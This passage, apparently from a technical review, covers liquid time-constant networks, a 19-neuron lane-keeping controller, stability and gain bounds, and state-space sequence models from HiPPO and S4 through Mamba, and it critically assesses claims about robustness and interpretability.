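When f is nonnegative, the right-hand side is a weighted average of h(t), A and zero, so it can't leave the permitted range however long the step. For the strong input and a 3-second step from zero, the ordinary Euler method gives 2.7, far outside the range. The fused step gives 0.675, which is inside the range but still well below the exact value of 0.855.

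Each new input requires several solver steps, which makes the network slow. To train it, Hasani and colleagues stored those steps instead of using the adjoint method.

The LTC network did best on four of seven prediction tasks. Its largest gain was in forecasting traffic, with a squared error of 0.099 against 0.169 for an LSTM, a widely used recurrent network whose gates control what it keeps and forgets. The LSTM was more accurate on handwritten digits read one pixel at a time, at 98.41% against 97.57%. Hasani and colleagues acknowledged that gradients vanish over long sequences, so LTC networks were not an obvious choice for long-term memory.

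They also claimed that LTC networks are more expressive than neural ODEs, because randomly initialised LTC networks turned a circular input into a longer path through activation space than neural ODEs did. Razzaq and colleagues rank LTC networks below general neural ODEs in expressiveness but above CT-RNNs. Their ranking is easier to defend, because a general neural ODE can take the LTC equation as its f. Path length in a randomly initialised network is only indirect evidence of what a trained network can do.

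### Removing the solver

Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks*, replaced the solver with a formula. They began with a single neuron that receives one input and has no connection to itself. Its solution contains an integral of f over the whole history of the input, which has no general closed form. They replaced the integral with an expression that uses only the present input:

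h(t) ≈ (h(0) − A) exp(−[1/τ + f(u(t))]t) f(−u(t)) + A

In the derivation, Hasani and colleagues also added a constant term, A/τ, to make the equation symmetric, so the neuron settles at A instead of at the LTC resting level. The table shows how both changes affect the example neuron for a constant input and a standard sigmoid, for which f(−u) = 1 − f(u).

| Quantity | LTC equation | Equation with the added term | Closed-form approximation |
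| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h after 1 second, weak input | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| h after 1 second, strong input | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Resting level, weak input | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Resting level, strong input | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

Hasani and colleagues proved that the approximation differs from the solution of the altered equation by at most |h(0) − A| exp(−t/τ). They call this bound tight, meaning that some inputs come arbitrarily close to it. For the example neuron, the bound is 0.90 after one second and 0.05 after thirty. The worst case is an input that stays low and jumps just before time t. The neuron's state has hardly changed by then, but the formula computes it as if the input had been high from the start. An obstacle that suddenly comes into view could produce such an input.

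In practice the approximation was more accurate than expected from these numbers. Hasani and colleagues put the parameters of a trained 19-neuron driving network into the formula and replayed recorded test runs. The output neuron matched the LTC version with a mean squared error of 0.006. The theorem covers only one neuron, so this replay of one network on one task is the main evidence that the formula works for a connected network.

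The network they recommend for most uses, called CfC for closed-form continuous-time, moves further from the original equation. The exponential made gradients vanish, so they replaced it with a sigmoid gate σ, and they replaced the constants with neural networks:

h(t) = σ(−ft) g + [1 − σ(−ft)] k

Here f, g and k are networks that take the input and the previous state, and t is the time since the last sample. The LTC theorems no longer apply, because there is no leak and no fixed level A. The state is still bounded if g and k are bounded, for example by a final tanh. At t = 0 the gate equals one half for any f, so the formula does not return the previous state when no time has passed.

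*Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control* (2023) drops t and works in discrete time. It treats f as an adaptive gate because a time constant no longer has its original meaning there. Used this way, a CfC is a gated recurrent network much like an LSTM.

Moving away from the LTC equation did not hurt accuracy. In predicting the motion of a simulated walking robot, a CfC had an error of 0.643 and took 0.08 minutes per pass through the data, while an LTC network had an error of 0.662 and took 0.78 minutes. A variant that kept the exponential formula had an error of 0.948. So the version closest to the LTC solution did worst of the three. (Razzaq and colleagues report that Cantini and colleagues have since worked out an exact closed form, with an efficient recursive algorithm for it.)

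### Steering a car with 19 neurons

The best-known use of LTC neurons is a lane-keeping controller. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) wired the neurons sparsely, in a pattern inspired by the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, and called the resulting network a neural circuit policy (NCP). A convolutional network reduces each camera image to 32 features, which 19 neurons with 253 synapses turn into a steering command.

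The 19 neurons are only part of the system, which has about 75,000 parameters in total, according to the blog article *Biologically-inspired Neural Networks for Self-Driving Cars*. The 253 synapses would account for only about 1,000 of these, even with four parameters per synapse. Most of the rest turn images into features.

Lechner and colleagues compared the NCP with a purely convolutional network, an LSTM and a CT-RNN. They tested each network's driving on clean images and with added perturbations of variance 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The LSTM did best in the passive test, in which the network does not control the car, but it failed to drive properly when the environment was disturbed. Results can differ between the two tests because, when a network steers, a small error shifts the car and changes the next camera image, so the network may soon receive images unlike those in its training data.

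Hasani and colleagues ran another road test for the CfC paper. They trained several networks on three hours of human driving, augmented with examples of recovery from bad positions, and installed them in a Lexus to drive a private one-kilometre road without marked lanes. Every network completed the road at 30 kilometres per hour, including the LSTM and the purely convolutional one, so the result can't show that liquid networks drive more robustly. The paper bases that claim on attention maps, which show the parts of the image a network responds to. Under heavy noise, the maps stayed consistent for the CfCs and the NCP but not for the LSTM or the convolutional network.

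The CfC paper also cites earlier experiments with mobile robots and drones in which LTC-based networks, trained on recordings, kept working when they controlled the machine themselves. In 2023, Chahine and colleagues tested drone flight in unfamiliar surroundings. New surroundings are a harder test than added noise because many image features that happened to predict the right action in training may no longer do so.

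### Dynamics, wiring or size

These results don't establish that the LTC equation makes a controller robust, because the NCP differed from the LSTM in its neuron model, wiring and size. In MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, Hasani credits both the mathematics inside each cell and the sparse connections between cells. Sparse wiring could help even without liquid dynamics, because a network with few paths from the image features to the steering command is less able to memorise accidental details of its training roads.

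The LSTM is also a less clear contrast than it seems. Razzaq and colleagues point out that its forget gate works like an adjustable time constant: the cell keeps its content for a long time when the gate is near 1 and loses it quickly when the gate is near 0. Both networks therefore have an input-dependent time constant, so this can't by itself explain why one failed and the other did not. CfCs kept steady attention maps without solving the exact LTC equation, which counts against that equation as the explanation.

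Hasani and colleagues argue that the networks are robust because the LTC equation has the form of a dynamic causal model, a tool from neuroscience for estimating how brain regions influence one another. But this form only describes how the model's own variables affect one another. If every training road had grass beside it, an LTC network could learn to steer by the grass, and its equation would still have the same form. Ott and colleagues' neural ODE for a rolling particle also classified well with the wrong mechanism.

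A direct test would vary one factor at a time by putting LSTM and CT-RNN cells into the 19-neuron wiring, putting LTC neurons into a dense network, and training all of them with the same convolutional front end. Until such a comparison settles the question, small size and sparse wiring are at least as plausible an explanation as the dynamics.

### What 19 neurons reveal

In ISTA's *New deep learning models*, Hasani names interpretability and robustness as the two main advantages of NCPs. In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), he says that the networks attend to the kerb and the horizon, and that one can identify the role of every cell in any driving decision.

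The first claim rests on saliency maps, which mark the pixels that contribute most to a network's response. In the CfC experiments, these maps came from VisualBackProp, a method for visualising convolutional networks, so they describe the convolutional front end, which is an ordinary network. Training the front end together with liquid neurons may change what it picks out, but the LTC equation is not used to interpret the map. A map that highlights the horizon also does not show how the controller uses the horizon. It could be judging the curve ahead or detecting that the car is tilting.

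Plots of each neuron's activity and time constant during driving support the second claim. Unlike the internal quantities of most networks, an LTC neuron's time constant, τ_sys, has a physical unit, so if it falls from 5 seconds to 1 as the car enters a bend, the neuron is responding five times as fast. Lechner and colleagues also plotted 13 NCP neurons and 64 LSTM cells against the steering output and described the NCP's dynamics as more concise. That comparison again confounds the type of cell with the number of cells.

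A plot of activity shows when a neuron responds, but not what the response causes. A neuron that becomes active in left-hand bends might turn the wheel, or it might follow another neuron that does. Activation patching can distinguish these cases, and it takes little compute in a network with only 19 neurons and 171 pairs to patch. For a short recording, a computer could even patch all 524,288 subsets. The same would be true of an LSTM with 19 cells, so the advantage comes from the small size.

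The interpretation also does not explain the 32 features. If one of them responds to both road edges and shadows, a researcher could explain every neuron correctly and still not foresee that the car would follow a shadow.

### A bounded controller in an unstable loop

The LTC theorems apply to the network under any input, but not to the feedback loop it forms with the car. A simple lane-keeping model shows when this loop becomes unstable.

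Let e be the car's distance from the centre of the lane, φ its heading relative to the lane, and δ the steering angle. For small angles, a car with wheelbase L and speed v follows

de/dt = vφ, dφ/dt = (v/L)δ

A controller steers back towards the centre with a target angle of −ae − cφ, and its output δ approaches that target with time constant T. A standard test on the combined linear system (the Routh–Hurwitz criterion) shows that the loop is stable only if

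T < c/(av)

With a = 0.1 radians per metre and c = 0.5, the limit on the time constant is 1 second at 5 metres per second and 0.5 seconds at 10 metres per second. A controller with a time constant of 0.8 seconds therefore holds the lane at the lower speed. At the higher speed it always corrects too late, and the car swings further to each side until it leaves the lane. Limiting the steering angle does not prevent this, so a bound on the controller's state does not prevent it either.

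LTC's first theorem is more useful here than its second because it gives an upper limit on each neuron's time constant. But a proof for a real controller would also need to limit how strongly the network responds to e and φ, and allow for time constants that change as the car moves. The camera is the hardest part because the network receives an image rather than e and φ, so the proof would need a guarantee that the convolutional front end extracts the car's position accurately on every road and in every light.

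### Liquid networks for groups of robots

Marino, Pacchierotti and Robuffo Giordano (2024), in *Liquid-Graph Time-Constant Network for Multi-Agent Systems Control*, extended LTC networks to teams of robots. Every robot runs the same network and exchanges parts of its state with its neighbours. The equation keeps the leak and the input-dependent decay, replaces A with a tanh of the input, and adds terms for communication. Marino and colleagues say that a network state starting between −1 and 1 stays in that range if the leak and communication terms meet certain conditions.

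Their second result concerns incremental ISS, which compares two runs of the network. If the network contracts at a rate c, the distance between the two states is at most the sum of

- exp(−ct) times the initial distance
- l_u/c times the largest difference between the inputs
- l_S/c times the largest difference between the communication graphs

The constants l_u and l_S measure how strongly each kind of change affects the state equation. With l_u = 3 and c = 2, an input error of 0.1 eventually shifts the state by at most 0.15. With c = 0.1, the bound is 3, which is useless for a state between −1 and 1. The third term matters for robots because the graph changes whenever one moves out of range. The original LTC theorems do not bound the effect of such errors.

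The published formula for c appears to be wrong because it uses the largest leak rate in the network. By the paper's own definition of contraction, it should use the smallest. For a network with two features, leak rates of 10 and 0.1, and no feedback or communication, the formula gives c = 10. But when f is zero, a difference in the second feature shrinks at a rate of only 0.1, so the claimed bound fails. Using the smallest rate instead would make the condition stricter, and some networks that pass the published test would fail the stricter one.

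Marino and colleagues also derived a closed-form version to reduce communication. Each solver step uses the neighbours' latest states, so taking ten steps per command requires ten rounds of communication.

Even a corrected condition would cover only the network. The network's output affects the robots' positions, which are fed back to it as input. A small-gain condition for that loop needs a finite limit on the robots' response. The car in the lane model has no such limit, because any constant nonzero steering angle moves it further and further from the centre. A proof for such a vehicle therefore has to treat the vehicle and the network together, for example with one Lyapunov function for both.

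### The word "liquid" in language models

LFM2 is a family of language models from Liquid AI. Razzaq and colleagues include it in their history of liquid networks and say that it scaled "liquid-inspired architectures" to between 350 million and 8.3 billion parameters. That phrase describes where the ideas came from but does not establish that the models contain LTC dynamics. The theorems apply to a layer only if a nonnegative f both speeds up the decay of the layer's state and pulls that state towards a fixed level. To show that LFM2 inherits the stability of LTC networks, one would have to identify such layers in its architecture. Even then, the interpretability of the driving controller would not carry over, because it depends on having 19 neurons.

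Liquid-S4, a hybrid that Razzaq and colleagues also describe, is more directly connected to the equation. It makes S4's state transition depend on the input, as in LTC networks, and the layer can still process a sequence in parallel.

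## Linear state-space models and exact analysis, 2020 to 2023

Hasani and colleagues could prove only bounds on the state and time constant of a liquid time-constant (LTC) neuron. From 2020, researchers also developed linear time-invariant (LTI) models, which control theory describes exactly, including their response to untested inputs.

### What HiPPO's matrix stores

A state of N numbers cannot hold an arbitrarily long input history. Gu, Dao and colleagues (2020), in *HiPPO*, asked which N numbers summarise the history best, and chose the coefficients of the polynomial that fits it most closely. The best fit depends on how much each past moment counts. Their LegT version counts a sliding window evenly, LagT gives less weight to older inputs, and LegS counts the whole history evenly. In each version the coefficients follow a linear differential equation, so a model can update them as inputs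 arrive without storing the old ones. (LegT involves a further approximation. Its update needs the input value that is just leaving the window, which the model has to estimate from the coefficients.)

With two coefficients, the LegS equations are

dh₁/dt = (u − h₁)/t

dh₂/dt = (√3u − √3h₁ − 2h₂)/t

The first coefficient, h₁, is the average of the input so far, and the second, h₂, measures its trend. For a constant input, h₂ is zero. For a steadily rising input u = t, h₁ is t/2 and h₂ is about 0.29t, and together they reproduce the straight line exactly. Further coefficients add curvature and finer detail. A researcher therefore knows what each number in the state represents before training and without a probe.

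Stretching the input in time does not change the LegS coefficients. On a task with missing data and timescales absent from training, LegS was 25 to 40 percentage points more accurate than recurrent and neural ODE baselines.

The factor 1/t makes the equation change over time, so S4, the next model in this line, left it out. *How to Train Your HiPPO* (2022) explains why the matrix still works. Without the factor, the state holds a polynomial fit on a warped time axis, and the importance of an input fades exponentially with age. The first coefficient then follows dh/dt = −h + u, the scalar example from the start of this report. The model is no longer independent of timescale, so it needs a suitable step size Δ.

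Replacing a random matrix with HiPPO's matrix in a predecessor of S4 raised accuracy on handwritten digits read pixel by pixel from 60% to 98%. But S4 trains the matrix, so the polynomial interpretation is certain to hold only at the start of training. In deeper layers, the input u is also a learned mixture of features, and knowing that h₁ is a weighted average of u helps little unless we know what u represents.

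### One layer, two ways to compute it

Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, introduced S4. If the state starts at zero, writing out the recurrence gives

y_k = CB̄u_k + CĀB̄u_(k−1) + CĀ²B̄u_(k−2) + …

The weight on an input depends only on how many steps ago it arrived, so the same weights apply at every position. The output is therefore a convolution, which a fast Fourier transform can compute for all positions at once. This lets S4 train in parallel as a convolution and generate step by step as a recurrence, and both give the same output in exact arithmetic. The later Mamba model lacks this equivalence because its recurrence changes with the token.

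The weights were hard to calculate because they involve high powers of Ā. Powers of a diagonal matrix are easy to compute, but diagonalising HiPPO's matrix produces numbers as large as 2^(4N/3). For N = 64 that is more than 10²⁵, while double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 digits. S4 avoids this problem by splitting the matrix into a part that a computer can diagonalise accurately and a simple (rank-one) correction. It reached 88% accuracy on Path-X, a task with sequences of 16,384 steps. All earlier models had done no better than guessing on this task.

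Having two ways to compute a layer can also hide instability, because tests that use only the training mode would miss it. *It's Raw! Audio Generation with State-Space Models* (2022) found that S4 matrices generally had at least one eigenvalue with a nonnegative real part after training. This caused no trouble in training, where the convolution has a fixed length, but it could make the recurrence diverge when the model generated audio. If one component of the state grows by a factor of 1.0001 per sample, it grows about fivefold over a training clip of 16,000 samples, but by a factor of more than 10⁴¹ over a minute of audio at 16,000 samples per second. The paper fixed the problem by changing the form of the correction so that it could not push an eigenvalue towards instability.

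### Keeping every eigenvalue stable

Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models*, dropped the correction altogether. In the resulting model, S4D, A is diagonal and its entries are its eigenvalues, so each can have its own constraint. S4D writes an eigenvalue as

λ = −exp(a) + ib

and trains a and b. The real part is negative whatever value training gives to a, and both zero-order hold and the bilinear method then produce a factor of magnitude below 1 for any positive Δ. An earlier diagonal model, DSS, had left the real part free. Gu and colleagues considered that sufficient for simple tasks with fixed-length sequences but potentially unstable elsewhere. They also proved that the diagonal version of HiPPO's matrix gives the same layer as the original when the state is infinitely large.

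S4D averaged 85% on the Long Range Arena, a benchmark of six long-sequence tasks that includes Path-X. S5, the model in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*, averaged 87.4%. S5 replaces a layer's many one-input systems with a single system that has many inputs and outputs. It computes the recurrence with a parallel scan, which combines steps in pairs and so needs far fewer sequential rounds than there are tokens.

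The Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU), which Orvieto and colleagues proposed in 2023, sets the eigenvalues of Ā directly instead of deriving them from a continuous-time equation. Each eigenvalue has the form exp(−exp(μ) + i exp(θ)), so its magnitude is exp(−exp(μ)), which is 0.99 at μ = −4.6. In exact arithmetic the magnitude is below 1 for every finite μ, but in single precision it rounds to exactly 1 at μ = −18.

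In models that keep a step size Δ, memory still depends on Δ as well as A. Training adjusts both, and *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (2025) emphasises how strongly the discretised eigenvalues depend on Δ. Assessing a trained layer's memory therefore requires examining the discretised matrix Ā.

### The memory limit

The response of a stable LTI model of finite size is a sum of decaying exponentials (apart from polynomial factors if eigenvalues coincide), so it eventually decays at the rate of its slowest mode. Some dependencies decay more slowly than any exponential, for example as 1/(t + 1)^1.1. With more modes, a model can approximate such a curve for longer, but some eigenvalues of A must then come ever closer to zero.

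In *StableSSM*, Wang and Li (2023) proved a limit on models that train their eigenvalues directly. If a series of ever larger models approximates a target relationship between input and output, and the approximation tolerates changes of up to β₀ in the weights, then the target's memory must fade at least as fast as exp(−βt) for every β below β₀. They measure memory by how fast the output is still changing at time t after a constant input switches on.

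The theorem assumes a real diagonal A, smooth increasing activations with bounded slope, and weights and hidden states that stay within limits that do not depend on the model's size. The target must also be causal, continuous and time-invariant, with a memory that eventually fades. With several layers, the bound gains a factor polynomial in t.

If training sets an eigenvalue directly to −0.001, adding 0.002 makes it positive and the state grows without limit. For the model to stay stable under every change of that size, all its eigenvalues must lie below −0.002, so the influence of past inputs must decay at that rate or faster throughout the model.

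Writing the eigenvalue as −exp(w) removes the problem, since adding 0.002 to w changes the eigenvalue by only 0.2% and cannot change its sign. Wang and Li proved that models with this kind of parameterisation can approximate any linear target in the class they studied, including those with slowly fading memory, and that the approximation is stable when only the recurrent weights are perturbed. S4's exponential parameterisation is therefore part of the reason it can learn long memory, although the memory of any trained S4 layer still decays exponentially.

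Long memory also makes training harder. As the factor λ of a discrete mode approaches 1, the bound on its output grows as 1/(1 − λ) and the bound on its gradient as 1/(1 − λ)². Moving λ from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore raises the first bound tenfold and the second a hundredfold. Wang and Li derived the formula λ = 1 − 1/(w² + 0.5) to keep the gradient in proportion to the weight w. On MNIST with a high learning rate of 0.05, it gave a test loss of 0.09, against 0.87 for the exponential form, while training the eigenvalues directly failed. At a learning rate of 0.005, the two formulas performed almost equally. Their averages on the Long Range Arena were also close, at 86.5% and 86.1%, so the new formula mainly makes training easier.

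### Reading one trained layer

Stable parameterisation fixes the sign of a decay rate but says little about what a layer does. For one trained LTI layer, a few standard calculations give that exactly. Take a layer with one input, one output and two modes:

h₁ ← 0.99h₁ + u, h₂ ← 0.5h₂ + u, y = 0.02h₁ + h₂

The table shows each of the two modes' contributions to the output separately. The memory constant, −1/log λ, is the time a mode takes to fall to 37% of its size. The impulse response is the output after a single input of 1. The gain is the size of the output relative to the size of an input that repeats forever at the given frequency.

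| Quantity | Slow mode | Fast mode | Whole layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory constant, in tokens | 99.5 | 1.4 | |
| Impulse response, immediately | 0.02 | 1 | 1.02 |
| Impulse response, 10 tokens later | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| Impulse response, 100 tokens later | 0.007 | about 10⁻³⁰ | 0.007 |
| Gain for a constant input | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Gain for a wave of period 100 | 0.32 | 1.99 | 2.09 |
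| Gain for an input alternating between 1 and −1 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The slow mode supplies only 2% of the immediate response but half of the response to a constant input. A researcher who looked only at the newest token would probably dismiss this mode.

This layer's largest gain across all frequencies is 4. This maximum is called the worst-case gain, or H-infinity norm. For any input, the output's total size (the square root of its summed squares) is at most four times the input's.

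Linearity also makes interventions predictable. Adding 1 to h₁ raises the output by 0.02 immediately and by 0.007 a hundred tokens later, whatever the input. Adding 1 to h₂ raises the output by 1 immediately and by less than 0.01 after seven tokens. Summed over all time, each intervention adds 2 to the output.

Eigenvalues alone do not determine what the layer does. If the output were h₂ − 0.02h₁, both memory constants would stay the same, but the gain would be zero for a constant input and 1.94 for a wave of period 100. The layer would respond to changes in its input and not to its long-run level. The state values are not unique either. In the S4 paper, Gu and colleagues use the fact that any invertible change of coordinates leaves the output unchanged. Two layers with very different states can therefore be the same filter. The impulse and frequency responses do not depend on the coordinates.

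### Hankel singular values and shrinking the state

Many layers have more state dimensions than they need, and memory constants don't show which ones are redundant. A mode matters if the input affects it strongly and it affects the output strongly. Two matrices called Gramians measure these effects. The controllability Gramian P adds up how much the input excites each direction of the state over time, and the observability Gramian Q adds up how much each direction contributes to later outputs:

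P = Σ ĀʲB̄B̄ᵀ(Āᵀ)ʲ, Q = Σ (Āᵀ)ʲCᵀCĀʲ

In the two-mode layer, the input excites the slow mode much more than the fast one (the diagonal entries of P are 50.3 and 1.3), but the output depends much less on the slow mode (the diagonal entries of Q are 0.02 and 1.3). The Hankel singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of PQ, combine both measures and also do not depend on the coordinates.

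Balanced truncation first changes coordinates so that P and Q become the same diagonal matrix, with the Hankel singular values on the diagonal. It then deletes the directions with the smallest values. The smaller system is also stable, and its worst-case error is at most twice the sum of the deleted values.

Here the values are 1.49 and 0.84. Deleting the smaller one could cause an error of up to 1.69 times the input, which is large for a layer with a gain of 4. If the output weight on the slow mode were 0.0002 instead of 0.02, the values would be 1.33 and 0.009, and one dimension would keep the error below 2% of the input, even though the slow mode's memory constant would still be 99.5 tokens.

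Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025) applied this during training in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*. Their method, CompreSSM, computes the Hankel singular values of each layer at a few points early in training and keeps just enough dimensions to retain a chosen share of their sum. For most tasks they tried four reductions in the first 10% of training, so that the rest would run faster. They tested it on LRU models and compared each compressed model with one trained from the start at the smaller size. The table shows accuracy averaged over the best three of five runs, with the state size in brackets.

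| Task | Full model | CompreSSM | Trained small from the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.5% (384) | 85.7% (93) | 81.8% |
| Sequential MNIST | 97.3% (256) | 95.9% (13) | 92.6% |
| ListOps | 49.7% (256) | 51.8% (82) | 46.3% |
| AAN | 87.3% (256) | 87.5% (84) | 87.9% |
| IMDB | 84.7% (192) | 82.2% (95) | 82.7% |
| Pathfinder | 98.3% (256) | 96.6% (35) | 97.3% |

CompreSSM helped on the first three tasks but not on the others. Chahine and colleagues explain that it cannot help where accuracy hardly depends on state size, as on AAN and Pathfinder, and that their IMDB models overfitted too early for gradual reduction to work. Even on ListOps, the advantage disappeared at 110 dimensions, where the compressed model scored 48.2% and the small model 49.4%. On CIFAR-10, compressing to 93 dimensions made training 1.5 times as fast as training the full model.

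Deleting dimensions early in training is safe only if unimportant ones stay unimportant. A theorem by Weyl limits how far each value can move in one training update, but a small value can still grow over many updates. Chahine and colleagues tracked the values and found that their order rarely changed after an initial period, which is evidence about these models but not a guarantee. The error bound also covers only one layer at the moment of truncation, and training then changes every layer. The bound requires fixed matrices, and Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, notes that it does not cover a Mamba layer with some modes simply deleted.

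### Fixing the gain in advance

In *L2RU*, Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate (2025) set a limit γ on a layer's worst-case gain before training, rather than measuring the gain afterward. They express the layer's matrices as functions of unconstrained parameters, chosen so that the gain stays at or below γ for every parameter value. Ordinary gradient descent can then train the layer, and the bound holds at every step.

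One of the two versions has a dense transition matrix and covers almost all systems of equal input, state and output size that satisfy the bound, but it has to process a sequence step by step. The other keeps the LRU's diagonal matrix and can use a parallel scan, but it excludes some systems that satisfy the bound.

To see how the exclusion affects results, Massai and colleagues trained the dense and diagonal versions on data from a known linear system with a gain of 3. The dense version recovered the gain accurately once γ was moderately above 3. The diagonal version's gain stayed well below 3 even with larger limits, and its prediction error was higher. In a benchmark that models the water levels in two connected tanks, the dense version had a test error of 0.316 and took 83 seconds to train, compared with 0.430 and 13 seconds for the diagonal version. Training could adjust γ in that benchmark,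 so it does not show how much a tight, fixed limit would reduce accuracy.

L2RU also bounds the gain of a whole network, which includes nonlinear functions between the linear systems. These functions end the exact analysis. Suppose a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, follows the two-mode layer. A single input of 1 passes through, but an input of −1 produces no output at all, so no one impulse response describes both cases. The combined system has no frequency response either. What survives is a product of bounds. If layer i has gain γᵢ and its nonlinearity amplifies by at most ζᵢ, the whole network's gain is at most

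‖E‖ · (1 + γ₁ζ₁)(1 + γ₂ζ₂) ⋯ (1 + γᵣζᵣ) · ‖H‖

where E and H are the linear maps at the input and output, and each 1 comes from a connection that carries a layer's input past it. L2RU scales H so that this product equals the chosen limit. For three layers with γᵢ = 4 and ζᵢ = 1, the middle part is 125, so H has to be small.

The product of the layers' gains is usually too pessimistic because it is reached only if every layer receives its own worst input. The two-mode layer has a worst-case gain of 4, which occurs for constant inputs. Its variant with the minus sign has a worst-case gain of 1.94 but blocks constant inputs. For the two layers in sequence, multiplying the gains gives a bound of 7.8, but the true worst case is about 4.6. This gap appears even without a nonlinearity, and each further layer can widen it.

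A bound on gain also does not always bound sensitivity, which is how far the output moves when the input changes slightly. The same product bounds sensitivity if every nonlinearity has a slope of at most ζᵢ, as L2RU's definition requires. Many SSMs, however, use gated linear units, which multiply one function of the input by another. The size of their output is easy to bound, but their slope can grow without limit as the input grows.

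Massai and colleagues developed L2RU mainly for control, where even a loose bound can be enough. By the small-gain theorem, a feedback loop is stable if the controller's gain times the machine's gain is below 1. If the machine's gain is at most 5, a designer can set the controller's gain bound γ to 0.19 and train the controller freely. The difficulty is then establishing the bound on the machine's gain. *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (2026) notes that finite simulations typically give only a lower estimate of this gain, but the stability proof needs an upper bound. For some machines, such as the car in the lane-keeping model, no upper bound exists.

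## Mamba and the loss of time-invariance, 2023 to 2025

The exact calculations for S4 and its relatives depend on matrices that stay the same at every step. Gu and Dao (2023) gave up that property in *Mamba* because fixed matrices prevent a layer from treating tokens differently according to their content. Their selective layer made state-space models competitive with transformers on language. But the layer has no single impulse response or frequency response, so its stability needs a different argument.

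### Where a fixed filter fails

Gu and Dao showed the problem with two versions of a copying task. In the ordinary version, the model reads symbols and must reproduce them after a fixed delay. This is easy for an LTI layer, whose convolution can put all its weight on that delay. In selective copying, random amounts of filler separate the symbols. A symbol may be 5 steps back in one sequence and 20 in another, and a convolution that covers both positions also picks up filler.

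The table shows accuracy on selective copying for three block designs, each with a fixed S4 layer and with a selective one.

| Block around the layer | Fixed S4 layer | Selective layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No gate | 18.3% | 97.0% |
| H3 (an earlier design with two gates) | 57.0% | 99.7% |
| Mamba | 56.4% | 99.8% |

A gate in such a block multiplies the values at each position by a factor computed from the input. Gu and Dao argue that gating can't replace selection, because a gate acts on each position separately and doesn't affect the spacing between tokens. The middle column supports their argument, since gates helped S4 but left it far from solving the task.

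In a second task, the model has to recall which token followed the current one when it appeared earlier. If "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text, the model should predict "Potter" after the next "Harry". Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba model on sequences of 256 tokens, and it still solved the task perfectly at 1,048,576 tokens. No other model they tested worked on sequences more than twice the training length, although memory limits kept them from testing attention models beyond 16,384 tokens.

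### Inside the layer

A Mamba layer processes each token in six steps:

1. It normalises the incoming vector and projects it into two streams, each twice as wide as the input.
2. In the first stream, a short convolution mixes the latest few values of each channel (usually four), and a smooth activation function called SiLU follows. The result is u_t.
3. Linear maps compute Δ_t, B_t and C_t from u_t. The softplus function, log(1 + exp(z)), then makes Δ_t positive.
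4. A scan updates the hidden state and computes an output y_t from it.
5. The second stream passes through its own SiLU and multiplies y_t. This is the gate.
6. A last linear map returns the result to the original width, and the layer adds it to the residual stream.

For one channel, the scan computes

h_t = Ā_t h_(t−1) + B̄_t u_t, y_t = C_t h_t + D u_t, with Ā_t = exp(Δ_t A)

A is diagonal with negative entries, typically 16 per channel. A and D are learned during training and then stay the same for every token. Gu and Dao saw no need to make A depend on the input, because A affects the transition only through the product Δ_t A, and Δ_t already varies. B_t controls which of the 16 state values a token writes to, and C_t controls which of them contribute to the output.

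Mamba's matrices change from step to step, so it can't use the convolution that made S4 fast to train. It uses a parallel scan, as S5 does. Gu and Dao's implementation keeps the large hidden state in the GPU's fastest memory and recomputes the states from the inputs during the backward pass rather than storing them. This recomputation runs forwards, so it avoids the growing errors that can arise when an ODE solver reconstructs a contracting trajectory backwards.

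The language results made Mamba widely known. With 2.8 billion parameters, it averaged 63.3% on a set of common benchmarks. Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text, averaged 59.1% at the same size and 61.7% at 6.9 billion parameters.

### Storing a token or ignoring it

Gu and Dao explain the role of Δ through a special case with one state number, A = −1 and B = 1. Let z be the value that enters the softplus. Then

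exp(−Δ_t) = 1/(1 + exp(z)) = 1 − σ(z)

where σ is the sigmoid function. With g_t = σ(z), the recurrence becomes

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t u_t

This is the gate of an older recurrent network. At z = 5, 99.3% of the new state comes from the current token and almost nothing remains of the previous state, while at z = −9 the token contributes only 0.01% and the state barely changes.

In selective copying, a layer can therefore give each symbol a large Δ and each filler token a small one. After 100 filler tokens, a stored value retains 98.8% of its size if the fillers have z = −9, but only 51% if they have z = −5. Every channel should ignore a filler token, so Gu and Dao first had the layer compute one number per token and share it among all channels. They later allowed a few such numbers per token.

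For a state number with decay rate λ, the share of a stored value that survives a stretch of tokens is

exp(−λ(Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_k))

*Sessa* (2026) concludes that long-range memory lasts only while Δ stays near zero. Keeping half of a value for a million tokens requires an average λΔ below 0.0000007, and a single token with a large Δ erases the value. By default, Gu and Dao start training with decay rates of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and with Δ between 0.001 and 0.1. The slowest combination keeps 37% of a value after 1,000 tokens, while a state number with a rate of 16 and Δ = 0.1 keeps 20% after a single token.

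A researcher who intervenes on an S4 layer by adding a value to its state knows in advance how fast that value will fade. In Mamba, the speed depends on the tokens that follow, so the researcher can compute the decay exactly, but only once the text is known.

Theoretical work supports the emphasis on selection. *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Selective State-Space Models* identifies the gating mechanism as the crucial design choice that makes selective models more expressive than S4. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics*, Shandirasegaran and colleagues (2026) proved that the gate learns to align with relevant features and ignore irrelevant ones. They checked this on synthetic data, where the relevant features are known, whereas in a language model researchers would first have to identify them.

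### What Mamba-2 simplifies

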